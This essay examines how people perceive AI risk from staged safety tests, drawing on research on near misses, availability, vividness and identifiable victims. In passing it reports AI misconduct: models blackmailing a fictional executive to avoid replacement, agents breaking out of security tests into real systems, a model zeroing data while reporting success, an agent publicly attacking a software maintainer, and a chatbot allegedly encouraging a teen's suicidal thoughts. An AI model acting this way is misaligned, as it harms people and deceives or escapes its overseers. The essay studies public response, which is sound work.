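In a survey of agricultural students in Ireland, close calls were associated with *more* concern. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter* reports that 106 students, about a quarter of the sample, had experienced a near miss on a farm in the past year. Between 78% and 91% of them rated the risk as high, depending on the danger. Among the 58 who had suffered a severe injury, 98% did. The close calls may not have caused the concern, since students who already thought farms dangerous may have been quicker to notice one.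 Still, a student who has just jumped out of a tractor's way would understandably think "that nearly killed me", while someone reading about a hurricane that missed might not.

Near misses therefore don't reliably reassure people, but the experiments give good evidence that they can do so, especially when people learn about them from a short account that mentions no damage. Most people also learn about staged AI scenarios from short accounts.

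### When it makes sense to feel reassured

Sandman also argues that reassurance can be a reasonable response. Consider a factory where a tank sometimes comes close to exploding. The risk is the product of two numbers:

explosions per year = close calls per year × share of close calls that end in an explosion

A safety engineer may know from other factories, for example, that 1 close call in 50 ends in an explosion. That engineer should treat each close call as a warning, because a rise from five close calls a year to ten doubles the expected rate of explosions, from one every ten years to one every five.

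The workers may not know how likely a close call is to end in an explosion, and have to infer it from the same close calls. By Laplace's rule, after ten close calls without an explosion, the chance that the next one ends in an explosion is 1/12, and after a hundred it is 1/102. To them, each close call is more evidence that the tank will hold. The engineer and the workers can therefore reason equally well from the same report and reach opposite conclusions.

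This reasoning doesn't justify reassurance in people who already know the odds, since they learn nothing new from a near miss. It also applies better to the fiftieth close call than to the first. Workers who had never imagined that the tank could explode learn from the first one that it's possible, so they should become more worried.

For many readers, the blackmail test was a first close call in this sense, because it had not occurred to them that an AI agent might threaten anyone. A reader who has since seen dozens of similar reports, none followed by news of a real victim, is more like the workers.

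### Why a staged test is not a near miss

No near-miss experiment has used an AI test, so applying the findings to staged scenarios depends on an imperfect analogy. Luck prevents the harm in a near miss, whereas the blackmail test was designed so that no run could hurt anyone, however badly the model behaved. A reader who says the people in the blackmail test were never in danger is therefore right, unlike a homeowner who says there was never any danger after a hurricane has narrowly missed. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of security tests are closer to near misses because the agents could reach real systems, but in those incidents the agents did intrude on real companies.

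People can still interpret a staged test in ways that resemble the resilient and vulnerable interpretations of a hurricane. They can also dismiss the test altogether, which is harder to do with a hurricane.

| What the audience concludes | Wording likely to favor it |
|---|---|
| The safety test worked | "Researchers caught the problem before it could hurt anyone, and have changed how they train the model." |
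| This would have happened | "The model sent the threat. In a real office, with the same access to email, nothing would have stopped it." |
| It was only a test | "In a contrived scenario, researchers got a model to blackmail a fictional executive." |

The pairings in the table are guesses based on the hurricane experiments. If they are right, readers of the first account would let an agent keep more access to their email than readers of the second. Researchers would also need a group that read neither account to learn whether either one had an effect, because the vulnerable version of a near miss seems to do little more than undo the harm of the resilient one.

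Concluding that "the safety test worked" is more reasonable than crediting the lucky manager in the mission experiments. The manager did nothing to deserve credit, whereas Anthropic's researchers found the blackmail because they were looking for misbehavior. But finding a fault doesn't fix it, and a test reveals little about faults that nobody thought to look for. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate, for instance, did not carry over to very different situations.

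"This would have happened" is too strong, because an agent in a real office would usually have milder options. It would be more accurate to say that an agent could do this if it faced a similar conflict, had similar access and saw no better way out. That is less alarming than the wording in the table, so it is harder for a company to be both accurate and frightening than it is for someone describing a hurricane that really did pass a mile offshore.

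Amodei's op-ed could alarm readers or reassure them. The line about the emails going to *your* wife encourages them to imagine the harm, as accounts of a vulnerable near miss do. The comparison with a wind tunnel is more reassuring, because when a model wing breaks in one, most people conclude that the aircraft maker is careful and are no more afraid to fly.

People who warn about hurricanes rarely face the third response, "it was only a test". Florida residents knew that Hurricane Dorian existed, whatever they thought about their chances. Someone who presents a staged test as a near-disaster must first persuade the audience that the test resembles something outside the laboratory, and vivid wording alone can't do that.

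Sandman advises showing people how close they came to harm, but only after convincing them that such near misses lead to real accidents at a known and worrying rate. Nobody can yet do this for AI, because nobody knows how many failures in staged tests correspond to one failure in ordinary use. Until someone does, people could conclude from a long series of alarming tests with no real victim that the danger is confined to tests. A single real case, such as the attack on the matplotlib maintainer, shows that it isn't, though the rate remains unknown.

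## Do vivid examples make a risk seem more likely?

Nobody knows the true rate of AI misbehavior, so people have to judge the risk by something else. They might use what Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called the availability heuristic, which means judging how common or likely something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples of it.

Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind often works, because people find it easier to recall common things than rare ones. It fails when something else makes examples easy to recall. In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five appear more often in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Words that start with K are much easier to think of than words with K as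 the third letter, such as "ask" and "bike".

Tversky and Kahneman also played people recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, and others reversed the sexes. When 99 people judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 chose the sex with the famous names, which was always the smaller group. Other participants tried to recall the names, and on average they remembered 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

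### Ease of recall and number of examples

People may have judged the lists by how easily the names came to mind, or they may have counted the names they could remember. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, separated these explanations by asking people to recall either 6 occasions on which they had behaved assertively, which is easy, or 12, which is hard. Those who had to recall 12 considered themselves less assertive than those who had to recall 6, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that they didn't often behave that way. If they had gone by the number of examples, they should have considered themselves more assertive.

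In a further experiment, summarized by Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998), participants could blame distracting music for the difficulty of recalling examples. They then judged themselves by the number of examples they recalled, and those who recalled 12 rated themselves as more assertive than those who recalled 6. *The availability heuristic revisited* reports a similar result for judgments of frequency, though with only 28 students. The students gave the lowest estimates when they thought something irrelevant had made recall easier, and the highest when they thought it had made recall harder.

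Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) analyzed the large literature on this effect as a whole, but the blog Replication Index has suggested that Schwarz's findings may be hard to replicate. If the effect is real, a single AI incident that comes to mind easily could make misbehavior seem more common than a dozen that a person struggles to list. People should also be able to discount a memory when they know why it comes to mind easily. Someone who realizes that they remember the blackmail test because it was widely reported has a reason not to treat the memory as a sign that blackmail is common.

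### Deaths in the news and deaths among acquaintances

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, examined whether availability affects how people judge real dangers. They showed 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, and asked which cause in each pair killed more Americans, and how many times more. They expected people to overestimate deaths from dramatic causes, which get a lot of publicity, and to underestimate deaths from "quiet killers".

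Many of the answers fit this prediction. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members knew strokes killed more. Asthma killed about 20 times as many people as tornadoes. Most students thought tornadoes killed more, but 68% of the League members got this pair right. The newspapers showed a similar slant. Homicide was 23% less common than suicide, but a local daily reported it 9.6 times as often.

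The study became a standard example of how news coverage distorts people's sense of risk. However, Pachur points out in *The perception of dramatic risks* (2024) that Lichtenstein and colleagues never tested statistically whether people misjudged dramatic causes differently from undramatic ones. Pachur ran the test on their data and on the only two later data sets that covered both people's estimates and media coverage, one from Germany (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) and one from Switzerland (Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, 2012).

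Pachur ranked the causes of death three times, by how many people they killed, how much coverage they got, and how many people participants thought they killed. To put the rankings on one scale from 0 to 1, he used

relative rank = (r − 1) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of causes and r is a cause's position, counting up from the lowest. Tornadoes were the tenth-rarest of the 41 American causes, which gives 9/40, or about 0.23. They were also the eighth most reported in the newspaper, which puts them 34th from the bottom and gives 33/40, or about 0.83. The difference of 0.60 measures how much the newspaper exaggerated tornadoes relative to other causes. The same subtraction with people's estimates measures how much people exaggerated them.

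The table gives Bayes factors for the claim that dramatic causes were exaggerated more than undramatic ones. A Bayes factor of 8 means the data are eight times as likely if there is such a difference as if there is none. A factor below 1 means the data are more likely if there is no difference.

| Data | Participants | Difference in media coverage | Difference in people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
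| United States, 1978 | 74 | 747 | 8.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 45 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 85 | 15,941 | 0.22 |

The media overrepresented dramatic deaths, though the German evidence for this is weak unless people's ratings are used to measure how dramatic each cause is. Only the Americans' estimates showed the same slant. Across the three data sets combined, the evidence favors no such slant in people's estimates by about seven to one.

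People's estimates did depend on how many cases they knew of in their social circle. For each cause of death, the Swiss participants reported how many deaths they could recall from the media, including films and novels, and how many among people they knew. Their estimates were especially strongly linked to the number of deaths among people they knew, and showed no link with the number they recalled from the media. Across all three data sets, the Bayes factor for a link was about 120 for the social circle and 0.17 for media coverage.

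Pachur concludes that people take into account where they learned of an example, rather than relying on whatever comes to mind. This fits the experiment with the distracting music, in which people also discounted a feeling of ease or difficulty once they knew its source. But the evidence is correlational and comes from average estimates, which can hide differences between individuals. It also concerns how many deaths people think a danger causes, so the news may still affect how much they worry or what they do. In Gallagher's study of flood insurance, for instance, people bought more policies when their local television stations covered a flood somewhere else.

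### Imagining what has never happened

People can also judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can imagine it. Tversky and Kahneman asked 118 people how many committees of a given size a group of ten could form. The answer is 45 for committees of two and for committees of eight, since every choice of two people leaves eight behind. But people gave lower estimates for larger committees, presumably because many separate pairs are easier to picture than many overlapping groups of eight.

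Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge unprecedented events similarly, by trying to think of a story that leads to them. An event seems probable if one especially compelling story comes to mind, and impossible or very unlikely if no reasonable story does. They supposed that many readers had thought an accidental nuclear war more likely after seeing a film in which an accident or malfunction starts one, but they had not tested this. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter provided experimental support in 1982, finding that imagining an event raised people's estimates of how likely it was.

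Tversky and Kahneman warned that a compelling scenario can make other scenarios harder to think of. The blackmail test presents one such scenario, and someone who pictures AI misbehavior as blackmail may not think of an agent that quietly replaces data with zeros and reports success, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in a later test.

### The vividness dispute

Information is vivid if it is concrete, easy to picture and emotionally engaging. Vividness differs from availability, since people may easily recall a dull fact they have heard many times. In 1980 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued that vivid information influences people more than abstract information. They thought people pay more attention to it, go over it more in their minds and later recall it more easily.

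Two years later, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". Defenders of the idea replied that many experimenters had barely made their messages vivid, for instance by showing a message on video instead of printing it. They also argued that participants in a laboratory have nothing else to pay attention to, whereas in everyday life many messages compete for attention and a vivid one would win.

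Frey and Eagly tested the second argument in 1993 by letting some participants pay attention to whatever they liked. To their surprise, the vivid message persuaded these participants less than the plain one did. In experiments by Collins and colleagues in 1988, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but the messages did not change their attitudes any more than plain ones did. People who design tests to be visceral may likewise overestimate how persuasive a vivid example is.

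*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. On average, vivid messages moved attitudes 0.31 standard deviations further than plain ones did, and intentions 0.39 further. If attitudes follow a bell curve, about 62% of people who got the vivid message ended up closer to its position than the average person who got the plain one, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect. Removing outliers reduced the effect on attitudes to 0.17, or about 57% of people.

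Even these figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages behind it, and those studies probably found small effects or none. The small studies in their sample also tended to report larger effects, a common sign that journals have favored positive results. The test for this pattern narrowly missed significance (p = .07 for attitudes and .09 for intentions), and they concluded that such a bias was unlikely. But with so few studies, p-values this close to significance are weak evidence against bias.

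The results varied widely between experiments. Vividness had more effect in studies whose participants remembered more of the message, though only eight of the studies of attitudes had measured memory. It also changed attitudes more when the topic was pleasant, such as a product for sale, than when it was unpleasant, such as a disease. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations, larger than the average effect of vividness. A warning about AI has an unpleasant topic, so vivid details may help it less than they help an advertisement.

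Personal testimonials influenced intentions more than other kinds of vivid material. The largest effect in the analysis, 2.22 standard deviations, came from an online study by De Wit and colleagues that compared a personal story with statistics. Such stories also include a named person, which may affect people for reasons other than vividness.

Attitudes and intentions also differ from judgments of likelihood. A vivid account of lung disease could make someone dislike smoking more without changing their estimate of the risk. The meta-analysis therefore suggests that vivid messages are somewhat more persuasive, but it doesn't show that they make a danger seem more likely.

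### Details that work against the message

Researchers have different explanations for why vivid details can make a message less persuasive. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, proposed that the effect depends on whether the details bring favorable or unfavorable information to mind. Smith and Shaffer (2000), in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, proposed that vivid details help when the images they produce fit the point of the message, and distract people when they don't.

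Their first experiment used health advice. A plain version said that alcohol slows people's reactions and so makes accidents more likely. A second version used images that fit the message, warning of "bloody, bone-crushing accidents". A third used images that had little to do with the dangers of drinking, such as reactions slowing "to a snail's pace". People rated the second and third versions as equally vivid, but readers of the second recalled 6.5 arguments on average, compared with 4.2 for each of the other versions. Each group had only about 15 people.

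In the second experiment, 288 students read a text arguing that airlines should not make every terrorist threat public. One version, based on Frey and Eagly's vivid message, called the people who make threats "foaming martyrs". That image undermines the argument, because anyone who pictures a fanatic on their flight will want to be told about the threat. Another version, with images that fit the argument, described a spotty youth making prank calls. On a 9-point scale, students who read strong arguments rated the proposal 6.5 with the prank caller, 5.8 with no images and 5.3 with the martyrs.

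Students who read the martyr version also distinguished less between strong and weak arguments, which suggests that they were thinking less about what the text said. This happened mainly among students who don't enjoy thinking hard, although the evidence that they differed from other students was weak (p < .09). Smith and Shaffer think irrelevant images take up room in working memory or discourage people from thinking about the subject.

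Blondé and Girandola found no sign across 31 experiments that images change attitudes more when they fit the argument. They may have missed a real effect, because it is hard to judge from a published description whether an image fits, or Smith and Shaffer's results may not generalize.

If fit does matter, the affair in the blackmail test is probably a useful detail, because it shows how an agent could turn private information into a threat. A picture of a red-eyed robot above the article would be just as vivid, but it would make readers think of killer machines in films instead of an email assistant with too much access. Similarly, the part of Project Vend that people enjoy retelling is the model's claim to be wearing a blue blazer, which makes the episode seem more like comedy than a warning about unreliable agents.

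### What people remember the next day

Vivid information may have an advantage mainly later, when people have forgotten most of what they read. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022) tested this with nearly a thousand people. Participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review of an imaginary product was positive. They knew that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so their estimates should have started at 50%.

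Each participant saw three products. For one they got a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. For another they got a story about a single review, such as one by Justin, who got stale fish from a rude waiter and vowed never to return. For the third they got no further information. They gave an estimate immediately and another a day later, and could win money for accuracy both times.

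A story and a statistic can justify the same change of mind. If 4 out of 13 reviews are positive, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 5/15, or one in three, that the next one is positive. After a single negative review, the chance is (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), which is also one in three. Justin's details might justify a somewhat larger change, since other diners could have met the same waiter.

| | Average change in estimate, immediately | Average change remaining after a day | Remembered the kind of information and whether it was positive |
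|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 points | 5.6 points | 27% |
| Story | 18.3 points | 12.3 points | 61% |

In the published version of *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), stories were slightly less persuasive than statistics at first but had more than twice the effect a day later. Over that day, the effect of a statistic fell by 73%, while the effect of a story fell by 32%.

The difference came almost entirely from what people remembered. Among those who correctly recalled what kind of information they had received and whether it was positive, stories and statistics had lost about the same amount of influence. Only 7% of participants could recall the exact statistic, while 45% mentioned details of the story unprompted. People don't seem to need strong feelings to remember a story, because 49% still remembered one whose details were neither good nor bad.

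Graeber and colleagues attribute the difference to interference, in which similar memories make each other harder to recall. The story about Justin and his stale sushi is more distinctive than a set of numbers about reviews. Several further experiments support this explanation. The advantage of stories grew when people had to keep track of six products instead of three, and shrank when the stories resembled one another. When people who received a statistic also had to imagine a typical review, the statistic affected their first estimate no more than usual, but more of its effect remained the next day.

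These results help explain the dispute over vividness. Most experiments measure people's opinions right after they read a message, when those who got the plain version can still remember it. Reyes, Thompson and Bower (1980) had already found that vivid evidence made no difference at first and influenced judgments only after a delay. Not every result fits this explanation, however. Shedler and Manis (1986) found that vivid photographs affected both memory and judgments, but that the change in memory did not explain the change in judgment.

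### What readers will keep of the blackmail test

The blackmail test has characters, a secret and a motive, so readers should remember it much better than a failure rate. A week later, many will probably still know that an AI threatened to expose an affair to avoid being replaced, but far fewer will remember any model's blackmail rate, or that it applied only to one contrived situation. The story may still influence readers who discount it as staged, since Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, found that false stories still shifted people's beliefs while false numbers barely did.

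The advantage may shrink as the number of such tests grows. Accounts of models that blackmail, leak and sabotage in simulated offices resemble one another, and Graeber and colleagues found that similar stories are harder to remember correctly. Someone who has read ten of them may recall only that some AI did something bad in a test.

People can remember the test well without thinking that blackmail is common. If Pachur is right, people who estimate how many employees an AI agent has blackmailed this year will search their memory for cases among people they know, and few will find one. They should therefore give a low estimate even if they remember the test in detail. But if they are asked whether an AI agent could ever blackmail someone, they don't need to count cases, and the test gives them a story of how it would happen. The same people could therefore seem unconcerned in a survey that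 asks the first question and alarmed in one that asks the second.

Judging a danger by how many acquaintances it has affected is sensible when the danger is common. In all three of Pachur's data sets, the deaths people knew of in their own circle followed the true frequencies more closely than media coverage did. But a circle of acquaintances is a small sample, and like the button-pressers' samples, it usually includes no rare events. Suppose everyone has 150 acquaintances who use AI agents, and hears about it whenever an agent seriously harms one of them. If this happens to 1 user in 10,000 each year, about 98.5% of people (0.9999^150) will hear of no case in a year. If it happens to 1 in 100, about 78% will hear of at least one.

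## Does it matter that a staged scenario has no victim?

Someone who hears that an AI agent has harmed an acquaintance knows who the victim is. The blackmail test harmed nobody, and the executive the models threatened doesn't exist. People may care less about the test partly because of the identifiable victim effect, the reported tendency to help a specific person more than unidentified or statistical victims.

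The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1968 about the value of saving lives. A new crash barrier may prevent one death a year, but nobody can say whose. Schelling observed that a particular person's death evokes guilt, awe and a sense of responsibility, but that "most of this awesomeness disappears when we deal with statistical death". The usual illustration is Jessica McClure, a toddler whose family received more than $700,000 from the public after she fell into a well in Texas in 1987. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, point out that the same money might have saved hundreds of children if donors had spent it on preventive health care.

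*Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) tested four possible reasons why people respond more strongly to an identified victim, such as a toddler in a well, than to a statistic. The toddler's story is more vivid, she is certain to suffer if nobody helps, and her accident has already happened, which makes it easier to assign blame. She is also the only person in the well, so rescuing her saves everyone in danger, whereas a crash barrier saves a tiny fraction of all drivers. Only this last explanation received strong support.

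Small and Loewenstein suspected that identifying a victim also mattered in itself. This is hard to test, because even a first name tells people something about the victim, and they may be responding to that. So Small and Loewenstein told people nothing about the victim and varied only whether the victim was picked before or after people decided what to give. They gave 76 students $10 each in tokens, then had them draw cards that made half of them lose everything. Each student who kept the money could share it with one of the losers, known only by a number. Those who drew the loser's number before deciding gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who drew it afterwards.

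They then paid 234 people around Pittsburgh $5 each to fill out a survey and gave them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. The letter described four families and asked for money to house one of them. People gave $2.93 on average if the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 if it had yet to choose, although neither group learned which family it was. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty.

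These experiments didn't show why a chosen victim gets more. When Small and Loewenstein showed the letters to 42 other students, the two versions produced no significant difference in sympathy or feelings of responsibility, though these students had no money at stake.

### One girl or three million children

The best-known experiments compared a real child with statistics. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid people at a Pennsylvania university $5 for a survey and then asked them to donate to the charity Save the Children. One request had a photograph and short description of a little girl, while the other gave figures, such as the more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. In the first experiment, people who saw the girl gave $2.83 on average, and those who saw the figures gave $1.17.

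Other participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. They gave $1.36 for the girl and $1.26 in response to the figures, so the lesson made people more consistent only by making them less generous to the girl. Adding statistics to the girl's story also reduced giving in a later experiment, where people gave $2.38 when they read only about the girl, $1.43 when they read about her and the figures, and $1.14 when they read only the figures.

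Small and colleagues argue that a specific person arouses sympathy, which careful thought can weaken. Statistics arouse little sympathy to begin with, so thinking carefully about them makes no difference. Consistent with this, people gave less for the girl after solving arithmetic problems than after describing their feelings, while neither exercise affected how much people gave in response to statistics. The direct evidence for this explanation is weaker. In the first experiment, people who read about the girl did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics, although their feelings were more closely related to how much they gave.

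In 2005 the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported that identifying victims increased donations only when there was a single victim. They asked Israeli students to help pay for a drug that would save either one sick child or a group of eight. A single child shown with a name and face received more than eight children shown the same way, and more than unidentified children. Emotional distress partly explained the difference. If the same were true of harm caused by AI, a report about one person whom an agent had ruined would affect readers more than a report about a thousand.

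### What larger studies found

In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results from this research. The average correlation between identifying a victim and helping was only 0.05, according to the psychologist Gilad Feldman's summary in a signed peer review of another study. That correlation corresponds to a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations. If gifts followed a bell curve, about 54% of people who saw an identified victim would give more than the average person who saw an unidentified one, compared with 50% if identifying the victim made no difference.

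The early experiments were far too small to detect such a difference reliably. Researchers need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, and Small and colleagues' first experiment had about 30. With groups of 30, only differences of about half a standard deviation or more are statistically significant. So if journals publish mainly significant results, the small studies they publish will show large effects even when the true effect is tiny.

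In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) found moderate evidence that this had happened. After they corrected for it, the average correlation in Lee and Feeley's data fell from 0.05 to 0.002, and the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

Maier and colleagues also ran a preregistered replication of Small and colleagues' study, using hypothetical donations. In the first of the original experiments, identifying the victim explained about 6% of the variation in gifts. In the replication, the figure was zero, with a 95% confidence interval reaching up to 0.3%, according to the entry on *Sympathy and callousness* in FORRT's online record of replications.

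*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024), another preregistered replication, repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 Americans. Participants read about one child or eight children who would die without an expensive drug, and said how much of an imaginary $5 they would donate. Names, ages and photographs didn't increase the amount, whether there was one child or eight, and didn't increase distress or sympathy either. People did offer slightly less when the children were Russian.

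The replication still leaves a puzzle like the one Schelling described, because people offered no more to save eight children than to save one. The $5 limit may be partly responsible, since many people offered all of it. The meta-analysis *Helping one or helping many?*, which covered 13,259 people, also reported that concern tended to fall as the number of victims rose. But Feldman lists several recent studies that found no such effect or the opposite, including one in which people gave more help to three adults than to one.

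### Can the original effect be rescued?

One objection to the replications is that nobody gave up any money. Small and colleagues' participants donated dollar bills they had just earned, and sympathy may matter more when helping costs money. Maier and colleagues' result is open to this objection. The objection applies less to Majumder and colleagues, who repeated an experiment that had also used hypothetical donations.

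Large studies with real money haven't found the effect either. Lesner and Rasmussen (2014), in *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving*, sent letters to 25,797 people who had given to a charity before. The letter about one identifiable victim did not bring in significantly larger donations than the letter about statistical victims.

Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023), in *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, ran two experiments with nearly 3,700 people. Participants could keep 60 pence and send 10 to a child in need, or keep 50 and send 50. When they knew these amounts, 91% made the generous choice for a child whose name, age and photograph they had seen, and 93% for a child they knew nothing about. Vu and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, since nearly everyone was already generous and identifying the child could hardly raise the share.

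But generosity had plenty of room to rise in another condition of the experiment, where participants had to click a button to learn which option was better for the child. More than half chose not to. Among those for whom the generous option meant giving up 10 pence, only 64% chose it for the identified child and 66% for the unidentified one. The other experiment varied only whether someone had already chosen the child. A chosen child did slightly better when participants could avoid the facts, but the difference could have been due to chance.

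The effect may also exist only under certain conditions. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found it among people in a bad mood but not among people in a good one. In Lee and Feeley's analysis, it was most reliable when the victim was a single child, shown in a photograph, who lived in poverty and was not to blame for it. An effect that narrow would be little help in predicting how people react when an AI agent leaks an office worker's emails.

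Identifying a victim may also affect people's feelings without affecting what they do. In the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, it tended to raise reported emotion but not willingness to donate. In one experiment, a letter from parents to a child who had died of cancer aroused more emotion than a description of a hospital's work but made people less willing to give.

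*New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes, for fundraisers, a 2026 review that also puts the identifiable victim effect among the findings that failed to hold up. The review relies on replications like the ones above, so it is not independent evidence. Overall, identifying a victim probably makes very little difference to how much people help, and may make none.

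### Helping a victim and believing in a danger

Even if the effect were large, it would not explain a weak reaction to staged scenarios. The experiments measured how much people would give to one victim rather than another. Donors to Save the Children didn't have to decide whether hunger was real or how likely it was to get worse. Someone reading about the blackmail test has nobody to help and has to judge whether AI agents are dangerous.

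These experiments also did not compare having a victim with having none. The girl, the millions of hungry children, and the chosen and unchosen families were all real. For a comparison relevant to AI, researchers would describe the same failure to everyone, but tell some readers that it had harmed a named person, others that it had harmed an unnamed person, and the rest that it had harmed nobody.

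The blackmail test identifies its victim by name, Kyle Johnson, and gives him a job, a wife and a secret. That is more than donors knew about anyone in most experiments on identifiable victims. If names and personal details were enough to arouse sympathy, the test should have aroused it. But Johnson is invented, which is unusual for an identifiable victim, and the research doesn't address how much that matters.

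The test also has an identifiable culprit, which is real, unlike the victim. According to Small and colleagues, an experiment published in 2005 found that people were angrier at identified wrongdoers than at unidentified ones, and punished them more severely as a result. News stories name the model that sent the threat and the company that made the model, so a staged scenario could make people angry even though it has no one to pity. However, the experiment studied human wrongdoers, not software. Feldman also suspects that research on identified offenders may have the same problems as research on identified victims.

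Another difficulty is that regulation mostly protects people nobody can name yet. If Schelling was right, their deaths cause the least alarm, and sympathy for one victim won't necessarily extend to them. The money for Jessica McClure, for example, went to her family rather than to preventing accidents.

### Victims and support for regulation

In the few experiments that measured support for policy, stories about a single victim didn't increase support more than broader stories did. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) reviews earlier work by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, who showed Americans accounts of either one poor person or poverty across the country. People supported welfare programs more after the account of national poverty. In another experiment, Hart gave people a news story about the danger of climate change to one polar bear or to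 many. Those who read about many bears supported climate policy more, but were no more willing to save energy at home.

One possible reason is that a story about one person can lead readers to ask what that person did wrong. Hart and colleagues cite donation studies in which portraying an individual victim could lead people to blame the victim and so be less willing to help. Statistics about millions of poor people make it harder to blame any one of them, and may suggest a cause that a government could address.

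Hart and colleagues measured both donations and policy support, because earlier researchers had usually measured only one. They showed 924 Americans an appeal for single mothers living in poverty. The appeal featured one named woman, five named women, statistics about millions, or one woman with statistics. Participants reported their feelings, said whether they would volunteer and how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate, and rated three bills, including one to spend more on emergency food and shelter.

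Appeals about one woman and appeals about many did not differ significantly in their effects. A second experiment, with 1,085 people, addressed a flaw in Small and colleagues' materials, which had presented the girl with a photograph and a story but the statistics as bare facts that didn't explain how a donation would help. Again there was no significant difference between one victim and many. So focusing on a single victim may not reduce support for policy, although earlier studies had suggested it does, and there is no good evidence that it increases support.

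Only one of the studies Feldman lists, by Byrd and Białek in 2021, is about getting people to take precautions. It tested whether an identified victim made people more willing to follow public health advice, and found no strong support for the idea. Public health advice is more like a warning about AI than a request for money is, because following it protects the reader as well as others. None of these studies of policy or precautions included a version in which nobody was harmed.

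### Adam Raine and Scott Shambaugh

Two real cases show how hard it is to tell how much a named victim affects people's reactions. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death, and it did not want ChatGPT to behave as the lawsuit alleges.

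On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Matthew Raine testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September, and OpenAI introduced parental controls later that month. In October, California passed a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

Public sympathy for one boy, Adam Raine, can't explain all of this, because the California bill dates from January 2025, before he died. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, had sued another chatbot company over her own son's death in 2024 and had campaigned for the bill. Raine was a child, he had died, and his parents had records of his conversations. Any of these facts could have moved legislators or the company even if newspapers had never printed his name.

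In late October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of some 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The figure can't serve as a comparison with the Raine case, because it covers people who may be at risk rather than people whom a chatbot has harmed, and because it came out when the subject was already in the news.

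The second case is the attack on Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer. In February 2026 he published an account of how the agent had researched him and accused him of prejudice in its post. The story spread widely. The agent posted an apology, and the person who had set it up later came forward anonymously. The technology site Ars Technica retracted an article about the affair because it contained quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh.

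Being identifiable did not guarantee Shambaugh sympathy. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post rather than to his account. The agent's post also named him, but it portrayed him as the villain. Like the studies in which a single victim attracted blame, this suggests that what an account says about a person can matter more than whether it names them.

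News coverage named both victims, yet one case led to Senate testimony and new product controls, while the other led mainly to discussion among programmers and people interested in AI. One obvious reason is that the first victim died, while the second suffered only a damaged reputation. To isolate the effect of naming the victim, researchers would need two real cases that differ only in whether the victim was named, and no such pair exists.

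A real victim can also influence policy in ways that don't depend on how readers feel. The Raines put pressure on a company by suing over the loss of their son, which nobody could do for Kyle Johnson because he is fictional. Matthew Raine could also answer senators' questions about what had happened to his family.

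## Can a staged or simulated event affect people as a real one does?

Most readers of the blackmail test know that Kyle Johnson doesn't exist, but the story may still influence them. Experiments suggest that people find it hard to disregard a story completely, even when they know it is irrelevant to what they have to judge.

### Praise for the wrong company

Musolff and colleagues asked 1,500 people online to estimate what share of analysts' evaluations were positive for each of four imaginary companies. Participants knew that every share was equally likely, so their best estimate at the start was 50%. For each company, they then learned whether one randomly chosen analyst thought it was good or bad. For two of the four companies, the analyst also explained this verdict in a short speech, for instance by praising the company's leaders.

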